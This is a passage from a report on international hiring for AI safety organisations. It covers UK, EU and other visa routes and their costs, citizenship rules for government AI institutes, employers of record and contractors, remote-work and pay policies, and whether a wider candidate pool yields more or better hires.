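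These totals are what the employer spends if it pays for everything, which the law doesn't require. The employer must pay for the licence, the certificate and any skills charge, which come to £3,536 for the engineer. It can leave her to pay the other £6,793, all of it due when she applies for the visa. An offer of "sponsorship" can mean either arrangement, so she should ask which one it is before accepting.

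Bringing a family costs far more. The skills charge applies only to the worker, but a partner would pay the same £6,793 and each child about £5,500, because children have a lower surcharge. A charity that paid for an operations manager, a partner and two children would spend about £28,000.

Sponsoring someone for a British visa for five years can cost a small business over £10,000, more than in many other countries, according to the House of Commons Library, as cited by Electronic Immigration Network. But the fees are modest relative to salary. For an engineer earning £50,000 a year, they add about 4% to five years' pay. The proposed American H-1B fee alone would add far more.

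#### The wait for permanent residence

Someone who loses a Skilled Worker job normally has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave, as on an H-1B. The government is working towards giving the most highly skilled workers up to six months.

Permanent residence, which the government calls settlement, removes the need for a sponsor. Most Skilled Workers have been able to apply for it after five years. In November 2026 the government confirmed plans to make the wait three, five or ten years, depending largely on pay. *How earned settlement will affect UK research* (Salmon, 2026) reports that a worker will need to have earned at least £50,271 in three of the previous five years to qualify after five years. Many early-career researchers earn less and will wait ten years. The change will also apply to people already in Britain. A partner who arrives with the worker will still be able to settle when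 the worker does.

Suppose the charity pays the engineer £48,000. She qualifies for the visa if the going rate for her job is no higher than that, but she faces the ten-year wait. Another five-year visa would cost about £9,965 at current rates, including the employer's charges. Raising her pay to £50,271 for three years would cost £6,813 before payroll taxes. The raise would therefore cost less than the visa, and she would be free to change jobs five years sooner.

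Overseas applications for Skilled Worker visas fell by 42% in the year to October 2026, according to *UK Skilled Worker Visa Applications From Abroad Fall 42%* (2026). The figure is weak evidence about AI researchers because it covers the whole economy, and the government closed the route to most medium-skilled jobs in July 2025.

### The Global Talent visa

A researcher with a strong record may not need a sponsor. The Global Talent visa is for leaders and potential leaders in research, digital technology or the arts. It has no minimum salary, and holders can change jobs, work for themselves or start an organisation without telling the Home Office. The visa costs £766, according to *Apply for the Global Talent visa*, and five years of the health surcharge bring the total to £5,941. The employer needs no licence and pays no skills charge.

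Most applicants first need an expert body to endorse them. *Work in the UK as a researcher or academic leader*, the government's guide for researchers, gives a decision time of about two weeks for people with an eligible research job, individual fellowship or grant. Others can ask for a peer review of their record, which takes about five weeks. The visa decision usually takes another three weeks for people abroad, so even the slower path takes about two months.

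The fast path suits universities better than AI safety nonprofits. The Royal Academy of Engineering publishes a list of employers whose research jobs can qualify. In July 2026 it included the Alan Turing Institute and RAND Europe, but no nonprofit dedicated to AI safety. The job must also require a doctorate or equivalent research experience. A job does not qualify if the advertisement describes a doctorate as desirable, and neither do support posts such as operations. At least three research representatives must sit on the interview panel, which would be hard for a team of five.

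Another path depends on grants. In August 2026 the government opened it to more than 100 research companies, including AstraZeneca and Jaguar Land Rover. Erdoğan stresses in *Global Talent Visa Expansion* that researchers must both work for an approved organisation and spend at least half their time on a grant from an approved funder, worth at least £30,000 and lasting at least two years. The one-year grants that many AI safety nonprofits rely on would be too short.

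Peer review is therefore the most likely path for a researcher at a small AI safety nonprofit, and it favours people with publications, much as the American O-1 does. The Nairobi engineer might do better under the digital technology strand, which considers work in industry, but she would still need recognition beyond her own company. Researchers can currently settle after three years. The government has not confirmed who will still be able to do so, because the Migration Advisory Committee is still reviewing the talent routes.

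### Do Britain's new AI measures help safety nonprofits?

In January 2026 the British business minister Blair McDougall promised targeted refunds of visa fees for people with skills in areas such as AI. He also announced that the government would double the resources of a team that recruits exceptional people from abroad, and that the team would focus first on AI (McDougall, 2026, *Industrial Strategy and Global Talent Taskforce*).

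In April the government launched Sovereign AI, a £500 million fund that invests in British AI start-ups. According to Mondaq, each company it backs can get ten funded visas, with decisions within one working day. A refund scheme that opened in June covers fast-growing companies in clean energy, life sciences and digital technology. It runs until March 2027, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Immigration Update* (2026).

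Most of this money will not reach AI safety charities, because Sovereign AI buys shares in companies to earn a return for the taxpayer, and a charity has no shares to sell. A company that tests AI models for paying customers could qualify, but a charity doing similar research would pay the full fees.

Two other changes could be more useful. The government plans to extend the High Potential Individual visa to graduates of the world's top 150 universities. This visa requires no job offer and lets recent graduates work for two years, or three after a doctorate. An employer could hire a graduate immediately and decide later whether to sponsor them. The government also plans to open a research exchange scheme to more businesses, BAL (2026) reports, with placements long enough for a proper research project. Neither visa leads directly to settlement.

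### The EU Blue Card and national rules

The EU Blue Card is a work and residence permit for highly skilled people from outside the European Union. Every member state except Denmark and Ireland issues it. Applicants need a degree and an offer of a job lasting at least six months, although managers and professionals in information technology can qualify with three years of relevant experience instead of a degree. The EU's 2021 directive requires countries to decide on an application within 90 days and lets holders move to a second member state after a year through a simpler procedure.

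Each country sets its own minimum salary for the EU Blue Card, between 1 and 1.6 times its average gross pay. Germany's was €50,700 in 2026, with a lower minimum of about €45,900 for computing jobs and other occupations with staff shortages. The Dutch minimum was about €71,000 for most applicants. A nonprofit paying €55,000 could therefore get a Blue Card for an engineer in Berlin but probably not in Amsterdam. Many countries also have their own work permits, and research organisations can use a separate EU permit for researchers.

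This openness has a limited effect on AI safety recruitment because few of the jobs are in the EU. It matters most for organisations that want to influence EU law from Brussels. Brexit made their recruitment harder. A London think tank cannot simply transfer British staff to a Brussels office, and an Italian researcher who wants to join a London team now needs a visa.

Ireland and Switzerland have separate systems. Ireland, where several American AI companies have offices, issues its own permits for skilled workers. Switzerland is outside the EU and caps the permits it gives each year to people from outside Europe, so an employer in Zurich can hire a German much more easily than a Kenyan.

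### Canada and Singapore

Canada is a realistic alternative for some technical staff. LawZero, a research nonprofit in Montreal, advertised for a mathematical scientist in summer 2026. Under Canada's Global Talent Stream, an employer that wants a software engineer or computer scientist pays C$1,000 for each post and need not advertise it to Canadians first. The government aims to process the employer's application in ten working days. The employer must promise to benefit the Canadian labour market, such as by training local staff.

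FAR.AI has an office in Singapore, where foreign professionals usually need an Employment Pass. In 2026 the minimum pay was S$5,600 a month for the youngest applicants and rose with age. Most applicants must also pass a points test based on their salary, qualifications and the make-up of the employer's staff. At larger employers, applicants get more points if their nationality is rare among the professional staff, which would favour a Kenyan. Applicants to small employers get a standard score on that measure.

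### Who can work for a government AI institute?

A foreigner with a valid work visa may still be ineligible for a government job. AISI, the European Commission's AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) all employ people to study the risks of advanced AI. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The table gives their usual eligibility rules, but individual job advertisements can be stricter.

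| Employer and post | Nationality | Residence and security |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, technical | Almost any, with visa sponsorship | Basic checks for all; vetting for some posts, usually with at least two years in the UK |
| AISI, non-technical | British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens with the right to work, and some others settled in the UK | The same |
| EU AI Office | Citizens of EU countries | No general residence rule; clearance for some posts |
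| CAISI | US citizens | Background investigation; clearance for some posts |

AISI is by far the most open of the three to foreign technical staff. Two years of residence is near the low end of the range for vetting. British departments have commonly asked for about five years for Security Check, a mid-level clearance, and ten for Developed Vetting, though they can make exceptions.

Residence rules can exclude citizens too. A British researcher who spent eight years in Berkeley may not have lived in Britain for enough of the recent past to get Developed Vetting. Moving to a hub can therefore make it harder for someone's own government to hire them, even though it makes them easier for most AI safety employers to hire.

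The AI Office's extra condition is about language. Commission staff normally need a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second. An Irish engineer who speaks only English would not qualify, despite being an EU citizen. Commission staff need not have lived in the EU, so an Italian living in Nairobi could apply. In summer 2026 the Opportunities Board listed a post in the office's Safety Unit that would have been open to that Italian but not to a Kenyan with the same skills.

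Even a green card is not enough for a permanent post at CAISI. The Denver manager is a citizen, so he would be a candidate for an operations job there if he could work where the job was based.

Foreign researchers can sometimes contribute without becoming employees. The independent scientific panel that advises the AI Office can include a minority of experts from outside Europe, and governments also buy research and testing from outside organisations. But a contract may have its own security conditions, and the contractor must still employ its staff legally.

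### Why governments restrict these jobs

Governments want the people who write rules or inspect companies to owe their loyalty to the country they serve, because these officials use public power. A foreign state could also put pressure on an official through relatives who still live there. Residence rules exist because vetting officers can check police, financial and employment records far more reliably for the years an applicant has spent in the officers' own country. A Kenyan applicant with a clean record in Nairobi may fail vetting because British officers cannot confirm it.

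Allied governments also share intelligence on condition that only people of certain nationalities see it. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country.

These reasons are strong for someone who reads intelligence reports on how a hostile state might use AI to build a weapon, but weaker for someone who writes software to test a publicly available model. AISI accepts foreign technical staff and reserves vetting for particular posts, which is evidence that a government can separate the two kinds of work. Nationality is also a crude test of trustworthiness, because citizens can leak secrets too. However, dividing the work makes a small team less flexible if, for example, two of its six members cannot attend certain meetings or take over a colleague's project.

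### How citizenship creates a local shortage

The 38 leaders whom 80,000 Hours surveyed listed European citizens with AI context among the people they found hardest to hire, along with people who could be great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience and Mandarin speakers. The summary published in September 2025 omits how many leaders named each group, so the survey is good evidence of a perceived shortage but not of its size. The summary also omits why citizenship mattered. Some leaders may have needed staff who could work in Brussels without a permit or later move into the Commission. Others may have wanted people who understood European politics and used citizenship as shorthand.

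A shortage like this can exist even when there are many foreign candidates. Suppose 100 people worldwide have the skills to work at the AI Office and would take a job there, but only ten are EU citizens. If the office has 15 vacancies, at least five will stay empty, even though the other 90 people would accept them. Advertising in more countries would attract more applicants whom the office cannot employ. Higher pay might draw some EU citizens from other jobs, but it would not make anyone else eligible.

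Location and qualification requirements shrink the group further. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that governance staff often have to live in Washington or Brussels, and that some public posts require a specific qualification, such as a law degree. An employer with all of these requirements may have very few candidates, even if many people apply for AI safety jobs in general.

In the forum post *Working in AI safety policy from a third world country*, lamparita (2026), who is from Latin America, observed that many influential jobs require US citizenship and asked whether moving to the United States was necessary. Moving would open jobs at think tanks that sponsor visas, but it would not soon open jobs at CAISI, because most immigrants can apply for US citizenship only after five years with a green card, which can itself take years to get.

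Britain's settlement plans could lengthen the same delay. A foreign worker normally has to hold settlement for a year before applying for citizenship, unless they are married to a British citizen. Someone on the ten-year path to settlement would therefore wait about 11 years to become eligible for posts reserved for British nationals. This would slow the growth of a group from which the government's own institute recruits.

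Training more EU citizens is a faster remedy. Leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey named the Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for careers in European AI policy, among the best ways for newcomers to gain skills. Commission officials could also take a course in AI safety, since they already have the required nationality and languages and lack only the technical background.

Nonprofits can ease the shortage of British candidates by hiring foreigners for jobs that citizens now do. If a British researcher leaves a London charity for a post at AISI that requires vetting, the charity can sponsor a Kenyan or an American as a replacement. But this works only if the charity has a sponsor licence, can meet the salary minimum and knows of a suitable candidate abroad.

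## How do organisations employ people who stay in their own country?

The Nairobi engineer would not need a work visa if she did the job from Kenya, but her employer would still need a lawful way to pay her there. It could use an employer of record, hire her as a contractor, open a Kenyan subsidiary, or fund a Kenyan institution to employ her. A funder could also give her a grant to work independently. The choice determines who handles her taxes and whether anyone owes her sick pay and paid leave.

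The table's prices for employers of record and contractors come from Deel's *Pricing*, the 2026 price list of a large payroll company. The subsidiary cost is an estimate from Remotely Talents' *Contractor vs EOR vs Direct Employee for Your First International Hire (2026)*. Both companies have a commercial interest in hiring abroad, so the figures are only a starting point.

| Arrangement | Who handles tax and employment duties | Cost on top of pay | Worker's benefits | Main risk |
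|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer of record | The employer of record | From $599 a month, plus local contributions | Those local law requires, plus any agreed extras | The fee never ends |
| Contractor | The contractor | From $49 a month, or $325 with legal cover | Usually none | Local law treats the contractor as an employee |
| Subsidiary | The subsidiary | $5,000 to more than $50,000 to set up, then yearly costs | The same as at any local employer | High cost for a small team |
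| Partner institution | The partner | Any share of the money the partner keeps for overheads | The partner's usual terms | The partner has different priorities |
| Grant | The researcher | Little beyond assessing the application | Usually none | The money runs out |

### How an employer of record works

FAR.AI employs remote researchers abroad through an employer of record. To hire the engineer, FAR.AI would agree on the job and pay with her and sign a service contract with an employer of record that operates in Kenya. That company would give her a Kenyan employment contract. Each month it would bill FAR.AI for her salary, any employer contributions and its fee, then deduct her income tax and pay her. FAR.AI would still decide what she worked on. A client can cancel Deel's service at any time, but it must follow local notice and severance rules when it dismisses someone.

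Deel's basic fee is $7,188 a year, about 6% of a $120,000 salary. Over five years that is almost $36,000, well above the roughly £10,000 a London charity would pay to bring the engineer to Britain. But she could start within one to two weeks, by Remotely Talents' estimate, and would not have to move.

A British organisation can employ the Denver manager in the same way. The duties in 80,000 Hours' 2026 vacancy for a *People Operations Associate / Specialist* include managing employers of record, deciding where the organisation can hire, and working out how to give staff in different countries comparable benefits. This is hard because an American may depend on an employer for health insurance, while a Briton can use the National Health Service.

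Even a small organisation can need someone to manage legal compliance across countries. Principles of Intelligence, a nonprofit that employs its overseas staff through Deel, advertised for a *Compliance & Operations Manager* in 2026. The manager would check that the organisation and the projects it sponsors obey the law. Roughly half the work would concern the United States, 40% Britain and 10% other countries.

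### When is a contractor really an employee?

A contractor is legally a separate business. The engineer would send invoices, pay her own tax, buy her own insurance and have no right to sick pay. An employer can arrange this within days. But some contractor jobs look much like ordinary employment. Apart Research's *AI Safety Operations Contractor*, for example, offered "full-time contractor positions".

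Whether someone is a contractor depends on the working arrangement, not on what the organisation calls them. *DOL proposes independent contractor rule to replace Biden-era standard* (Gregston, 2026) describes a proposed American test whose two core factors are how much control the employer has and whether the worker can make a profit or a loss. The US Department of Labor has since finalised the rule with some changes. Under such a test, an engineer who quotes a price for a testing tool, chooses her own hours and has other clients is probably a contractor. If she works 40 hours a week for a fixed monthly payment, and a manager assigns her tasks and approves her holidays, she is probably an employee.

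In the United States, whether a worker is an employee or a contractor determines whether they have a right to the federal minimum wage and overtime pay. Employers need not cover contractors with unemployment or workers' compensation insurance, according to JD Supra's *Worker Classification in Focus*. The status of an engineer in Kenya would depend mainly on Kenyan law. Countries define the two categories differently, and Remote People, which sells employment services, warns that an employer who misclassifies a worker may owe back pay, benefits and penalties.

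Deel charges $325 a month, instead of $49, to act as "contractor of record" and take on the liability for classifying the worker. The extra $3,312 a year effectively insures the employer against misclassification, but the worker still has no sick pay. Principles of Intelligence offers either employment or a contract, depending on location and what the candidate prefers. Some people prefer to contract because they want other clients, but their preference does not settle whether the law treats them as contractors or employees.

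### Subsidiaries, partners and grants

A subsidiary makes sense once an employer has several people in one country. If a subsidiary costs $25,000 to set up and $15,000 a year to run, it would never pay for itself with one employee, because an employer of record would cost only about half the annual running cost. With six employees, the organisation would avoid about $43,000 a year in employer-of-record fees and recover the set-up cost within a year.

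FAR.AI opened its first office outside the United States in Singapore in July 2026, and employs its staff there directly. *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026) emphasises research partnerships with two government agencies and the National University of Singapore, rather than payroll savings. Time zones are another reason to have a whole team there. At 9 a.m. in Berkeley it is midnight or 1 a.m. in Singapore, so a lone employee there would hardly ever share normal working hours with the main office.

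An organisation with no subsidiary in a country can still become liable for tax there if officials decide that it has a "permanent establishment", or taxable presence. Global Workplace Insider's *OECD 2025 update* (2026) explains that this can affect corporate tax, payroll tax and the employee's own income tax. In November 2025 the OECD (2025), a group of mostly rich countries, published guidance on when a home office creates a permanent establishment. According to EY's *OECD 2025 Update* (2025), this depends on whether the employee spends at least half their working time in the home office and whether the employer has a commercial reason for them to be in that country.

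The engineer would work from home all the time, so the second condition would decide her case. A nonprofit that hired her for her skills and had no customers in Kenya could argue that it had no commercial reason to be there. But the guidance is for treaties based on the OECD's model, and Kenya is not an OECD member. The nonprofit should therefore get local advice, even if it uses an employer of record.

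A foreign organisation can employ someone through a local partner institution that already has a payroll. A university in Nairobi could employ the engineer on its usual terms while a nonprofit in London paid for the post. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a similar division of work. The foundation provided money and research oversight, AI Safety South Africa ran the programme in Cape Town, and the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative took part. The foreign organisation gives up some control in such arrangements because it cannot reassign its partner's employees.

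A researcher who lives on a grant has no employer, so they have to report the income, arrange health cover and find people to discuss the work with themselves. This suits experienced researchers better than newcomers. If the funder sets the hours and assigns the tasks, the grant starts to resemble wages. Some grantees use a fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that receives the money and takes responsibility for how the project spends it.

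### Why "remote" rarely means worldwide

Many remote jobs require some shared working hours. For a *Research Scientist*, FAR.AI has asked for two hours of overlap with the Berkeley working day, which would keep an engineer in Nairobi at work until nine or ten in the evening. It asked for at least three hours for a *Digital Media Manager*. For a *Recruiter*, who would talk to colleagues and candidates for much of the day, it asked for at least five hours of overlap with US Pacific or Central time. In Nairobi, five hours would mean working until at least ten at night, and possibly until one in the morning.

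80,000 Hours' *Recruiting Associate / Specialist* (2026) asks remote staff to work at least four hours between 9am and 6pm London time. The engineer could do this without working late, but the Denver manager would have to start at 7am. The year before, 80,000 Hours' *Recruiting Associate/Specialist* restricted similar jobs to "Europe–Americas time zones". A required number of hours is fairer than a list of zones because it lets candidates decide whether to get up early.

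Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, is fully remote, but its time zone limits vary by job. *Researcher / Senior Researcher* is open to people in many countries from Pacific Time to Central European Time, which leaves Nairobi an hour or two too far east. *Researcher, Evaluations* is open to applicants in all time zones, with a preference for people who can overlap with Pacific Time and Greenwich Mean Time. The engineer should read each advertisement rather than rule out the employer.

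Payroll also limits where organisations can hire. In its listing for *Engineering Lead, Benchmarking*, Epoch AI expects to be "legally able to hire in many countries" and invites applicants to ask about theirs. Deel's *How a non-profit director streamlined global HR and compliance* describes complications including Kenya's income tax bands and the extra month's salary that workers receive in Brazil. Payments are also unpredictable in countries that banks consider risky and avoid. An employer that has already solved these problems for one employee in Kenya can hire a second there more easily.

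"Remote in the US" is much narrower. The jobs site Built In NYC lists a FAR.AI project-planning job as remote within the United States, although FAR.AI recruits researchers in most countries. The Denver manager could apply for such a job, but the engineer could not do it from home. Employers may restrict such jobs because they already have an American payroll, or because the work involves American suppliers and events.

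Sanctions rule out almost all hiring in some countries. An American nonprofit generally cannot pay someone in Iran or North Korea without government permission, even through an employer of record. Deel, which provides employer-of-record services, has advertised for a *Senior Manager, OFAC & Sanctions Compliance* to oversee its own sanctions controls. Export rules depend on the work as well as the country. An engineer abroad who downloads controlled technical files from a server in Berkeley is receiving an export from the United States, but most published research is exempt from these controls.

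Some employers must also meet their clients' security requirements. Moonshot, a British organisation unrelated to the Chinese AI company, checks that candidates for a job involving AI model safety can work in the UK and pass any security clearance its clients require.

Remote staff may still need visas for travel. Epoch AI prefers people who can attend its three retreats a year, and Principles of Intelligence wanted its new manager to spend three weeks in Belgrade before starting remote work. For its 2026 *Headhunting Associate / Specialist* vacancy, 80,000 Hours ends the selection process with an assessment lasting several days, preferably in person. Whether candidates are paid depends partly on their right to work in the country where they take the assessment.

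### Should pay depend on where someone lives?

The same headhunting vacancy, republished in full on the jobs site Escape the City, lists five salary ranges for identical work. De Santis gives the same London range in the organisation's own announcement.

| Where the headhunter lives | Salary |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | $136,000–176,000 |
| Washington DC | $119,000–155,000 |
| Elsewhere in the United States | $104,000–135,000 |
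| London | £84,000–109,000 |
| Anywhere else | £72,000–94,000 |

Someone in Denver would earn about 23% less than someone in San Francisco, and someone outside the United States and London would earn about 14% less than a Londoner. At $1.30 to the pound, the lowest range is about $94,000 to $122,000, so a headhunter in Nairobi would earn only about a tenth less than one in Denver. The range is the same for Nairobi and Zurich, although living in Zurich costs far more. 80,000 Hours sets individual salaries with a calculator that all its staff can see, and this may produce different salaries in the two cities.

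The London salary range is £12,000 to £15,000 higher than the range for remote staff abroad. That gap is more than twice Deel's basic fee, so an employer paying these salaries could hire in Nairobi through an employer of record and still save money.

Employers differ in how much they reveal about pay for remote staff. Safe AI Forum starts from American salaries and adjusts them for location. GovAI is open to remote staff but advertises salary ranges only for London and Washington, so a candidate in Kenya has to ask. A recruiter at FAR.AI would earn $110,000 to $140,000, depending on experience, whether in Berkeley or elsewhere.

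Setting salaries by location helps a nonprofit stretch a fixed grant. Holloway's *Local vs. Global Based Salary*, part of a guide to remote work, describes lower wages outside the big technology cities as one of the main incentives to hire remotely. Fairness is another argument for it, because equal salaries leave someone who rents in San Francisco much worse off than a colleague in Nairobi. GitLab's *The Compensation Calculator*, from a software company that calculates pay for more than 200 regions, adds that a formula reduces negotiation. Less negotiation should help newcomers like the engineer, who may not know what people in Berkeley earn.

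One argument against location pay is that the engineer's tools are worth the same to AI safety wherever she builds them. Flights, laptops and tuition fees abroad do not get cheaper because she lives in Kenya, and a foreign technology company might offer her the same pay as its American staff. Location pay can also penalise people for moving. Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to donate, recalculates salaries after any significant change of location, so a parent who moves to a cheaper town to be near family could take a pay cut.

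One participant in a debate among effective altruists favoured adjusting salaries only partly for living costs, and thought employers should consider what each candidate would cost, which usually favours people in cheaper places. Considering cost could help the engineer get hired by an employer with doubts about remote work, and a partial adjustment would still leave her well paid by local standards.

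AIM, which trains people to found charities, bases its stipends on personal circumstances instead. It announced in *Public service announcement* that it had replaced a flat stipend of £1,900 a month with amounts that participants choose themselves. It expects most to choose between $2,000 and $5,000. A father of two in Denver could then ask for more than a single graduate in San Francisco, but the system depends on people being honest about what they need.

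### What can local groups offer?

The engineer may be able to get research experience without leaving Nairobi. The ILINA Program, based there, trains Africans in AI safety research, and its Junior Research Fellowship for early-career researchers had a technical and a governance track in 2026. In the fellowship's fifth round, ILINA wanted some governance fellows to turn evidence, such as AI evaluation results, into recommendations for African policymakers. People with that expertise could be useful to governments in the region, but technical researchers have few specialist employers nearby.

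Foreign funders can pay for work done locally, as they have at AI Safety South Africa. It received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for general support and $134,000 from the UK's AI Security Institute for research on evaluations, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. A South African could therefore contribute to the institute's work without meeting its residence rules or moving to London. The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, in Cape Town, aimed for 12 to 15 fellows.

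Funding is less secure elsewhere. An organiser of AI safety courses in Ibadan, Nigeria, wrote in an online post that there was almost no money for the work and that most people in Africa who did it had other jobs. The organiser estimated that fewer than about ten people on the continent did such work. That looks too low, and the organiser had not heard of one of the African centres that a reader recommended.

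A Brazilian researcher who mapped AI safety work in Latin America in 2026 found similar interest and similarly weak institutions there. The largest community is probably the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, which has a couple of hundred members. It runs courses and weekly workshops where members reproduce recent papers in code, and offers a six-month scholarship with a mentor and a stipend. Members have published research, much of it from short competitions and workshops. But two of the region's best-known programmes, Condor Camp in Brazil and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City, have closed.

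The researcher found no university laboratory in the region devoted to technical AI safety, and no operating government AI safety institute. Open Philanthropy had been the main funder, giving roughly $800,000 across a handful of grants. That would pay five people $80,000 a year for two years, with nothing left for rent or equipment. Programmes that rely on one or two foreign funders can close quickly when the funders' priorities change, and this dependence makes some local institutions wary of joining.

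None of these groups appears to have published how many people it has placed in jobs, or how many of them stayed in the region. The Latin American map concludes that the training mostly sends people out of the region. This is one informed person's judgement, but it is plausible, because someone who finishes a scholarship in Buenos Aires and wants to work on AI safety full time has almost no specialist employers to apply to there.

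FAR.AI's Singapore office is a more promising source of jobs because it offers permanent research posts rather than training. FAR.AI has not announced how many people will work there or how many it will recruit locally, and some posts may go to foreigners who move to Singapore.

Remote employment could also keep trained people in their own countries. A researcher in Buenos Aires who works nine to five shares three or four working hours with Berkeley and five or six with a London office open from nine to six, which is enough for several of the jobs above. If that researcher spent an evening a week at the local hub, its members would have a mentor whose standards a foreign employer already knew.

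## Would a wider pool bring more hires or better ones?

Remote contracts, visa sponsorship and new hubs let employers consider more people. Whether this leads to more hires or better ones depends on why jobs stay unfilled and how well employers can judge applicants they don't know.

### Evidence from people trying to get in

The two career changers who asked senior staff about their hiring channels did 25 more interviews in 2026, with 18 experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety and seven leaders and recruiters. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law, government and communications. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting a family.

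Employers had plenty of applicants. One received 670 applications for a single post, and one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready for the next stage. But a promising CV does not guarantee good work. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled.

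The selection process could also lose good people. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, with two work tests totalling eight hours. Multi-day in-person tests caused problems with travel, visas and time off, and questions about values favoured people who knew the community's events and vocabulary. Three organisations found it hard to judge experience from outside the field, and nine candidates did not know what employers were looking for.

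These interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. The interviewers found most of the professionals through their own first article, which described how hard it was for outsiders to enter the field, so people who had moved into it easily had less reason to respond. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had found work from those still looking. They spoke to only seven people on the hiring side, so one manager's figure of 20 promising candidates per round may be unusual.

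*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes one attempt in more detail. Marais, a freelance web designer and developer, spent six months treating her paid work like a side project. She redesigned web pages for two organisations as a volunteer, took a short course and attended a conference in London. By June she had some promising leads but no paid contract, and she worried that few people would persist that long. She also wanted more opportunities that don't require moving for months at a time.

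People who replied to Marais disagreed about what her experience meant. One argued that nobody would have to work unpaid for months to get a job if employers badly needed generalists, so the shortage must be of highly skilled ones. A communications specialist with more than 20 years' experience wondered whether there was a shortage at all, since employers might already be hiring the best people. Another reader worried that the process favours those who can afford a long period without secure work. An organiser of a career bootcamp, commenting on *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, was surprised to hear of a shortage of senior people, because the bootcamp attracted many who wanted to enter the field.

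Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, explained in a reply to Marais why advertisements may fail to attract the right ones. The word "senior" can put off talented young people. An advertisement for people who can do a certain task mostly tests their self-confidence, and one for people who have already done it excludes those who could learn. West's trusted acquaintances know what he means by "highly skilled", but he acknowledged that relying on them "means I don't hire from outside my circle".

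### How many people would each remedy add?

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 people qualified for a job in a hub, 40% have a contact at an employer, 50% can live in the hub and 60% need no visa sponsorship. If these conditions are independent, 400 people have a contact, 200 of them can live in the hub, and 120 of those need no sponsorship. If the conditions overlap fully, everyone with a contact also meets the other two, so 400 people meet all three.

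| Barrier removed | Pool if the conditions are independent | Pool if they overlap fully |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 400 |
| Visas | 200 | 400 |
| Location | 240 | 400 |
| Contacts | 300 | 500 |
| Location and visas | 400 | 400 |
| Contacts and visas | 500 | 500 |
| Contacts and location | 600 | 600 |

Removing the visa barrier raises the pool from 120 to 200 if needing sponsorship is independent of lacking a contact. It adds nobody if everyone who needs sponsorship also lacks a contact. The truth is probably between these cases, so an employer that offers visas but still hires through its contacts should expect to add fewer than 80 people to the pool.

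In this example, removing the need for contacts adds more people than any other single remedy, but only because fewer people have contacts than meet either of the other two requirements.

People who become available still have to apply. *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post* describes a former Google employee's attempt in May 2026 to interest laid-off technology workers in AI safety. The post, promoted with a small advertising grant, was shown 118,000 times. It led to 27 booked calls, about 11 of which had taken place when the organiser wrote up the results. Many callers needed an introduction to the whole subject, and five seemed promising enough to stay in touch with. By July, one mid-career programme lead had won a place on a residency and an operations candidate had reached the late stages of interviews for a job, but the organiser had not yet reported a hire.

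### What if supervisors or money limit the number of posts?

A wider pool adds no hires if the number of posts is fixed. An organisation with money for two researchers will hire two, whether it chooses from 120 people or 400. If it hires the engineer, it turns someone else down, and the field gains only the difference between her work and what that person would have done in the post. The person turned down may still do something useful elsewhere.

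A shortage of supervisors can also limit how many people an employer can hire, as it does for many of the employers that MATS interviewed. Some large organisations also had internal headcount rules that stopped them from growing even when they had the capacity. Advertising jobs in more places, such as Nairobi, would not remove either limit.

This objection is weaker when posts stay empty because the employer can't find anyone suitable. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a manager at Coefficient Giving wrote that the organization routinely ends hiring rounds with fewer hires than planned. The manager expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. If Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually sits unused for another year.

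Coefficient Giving extended the deadline for that round because too few people had applied. It received more than 1,500 applications, according to a rejection email that an applicant later posted. Readers asked why Coefficient Giving didn't hire the runners-up. The manager replied that it sometimes does, but it won't hire people below its standard, partly because managers' time is scarce. It can also take on only so many people early in their careers before it needs more experienced managers.

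One reader replied that Coefficient Giving should therefore hire more managers. If that is right, a wider pool will help most by including people who can supervise others. One new manager who can supervise three researchers could make four hires possible. Founders can have an even larger effect because they create new posts. Much of Coefficient Giving's success in starting large new organisations has come from finding founders outside its immediate networks.

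A wider pool is therefore most likely to bring more hires in senior jobs. It will probably have little effect on junior research jobs until the field has more supervisors, because another thousand good applicants would compete for the same few places.

### How much better is the best person in a larger pool?

Even if the number of hires is fixed, a wider pool may let employers hire better people. If candidates' future performance follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, about two-thirds of them will be within one standard deviation of the mean. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the best of 100 people will on average be 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 200 will be 2.75 above it. Doubling the pool from 100 to 200 therefore raises the best candidate's expected performance by about 0.24 standard deviations.

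*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that leads to the same result. For a pool of *n* people, the expected best is about (0.2069 × ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴, where ln is the natural logarithm. The double logarithm grows very slowly, so each extra applicant adds less than the one before. Going from 200 people to 400 adds about 0.22 standard deviations, but the employer has to assess another 200 people.

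An employer cannot observe future performance, so it relies on scores from tests and interviews. The validity of a score is its correlation with later performance, where 0 means the score is useless and 1 means it is a perfect guide. The top scorer's expected performance is the top score multiplied by the validity, with both score and performance measured in standard deviations above the mean. With a validity of 0.5, the top scorer among 100 people will on average perform 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, and the top scorer among 200 will perform 1.37 above it. Doubling the pool therefore raises the top scorer's expected performance by about 0.12 standard deviations, half the increase in the top score.

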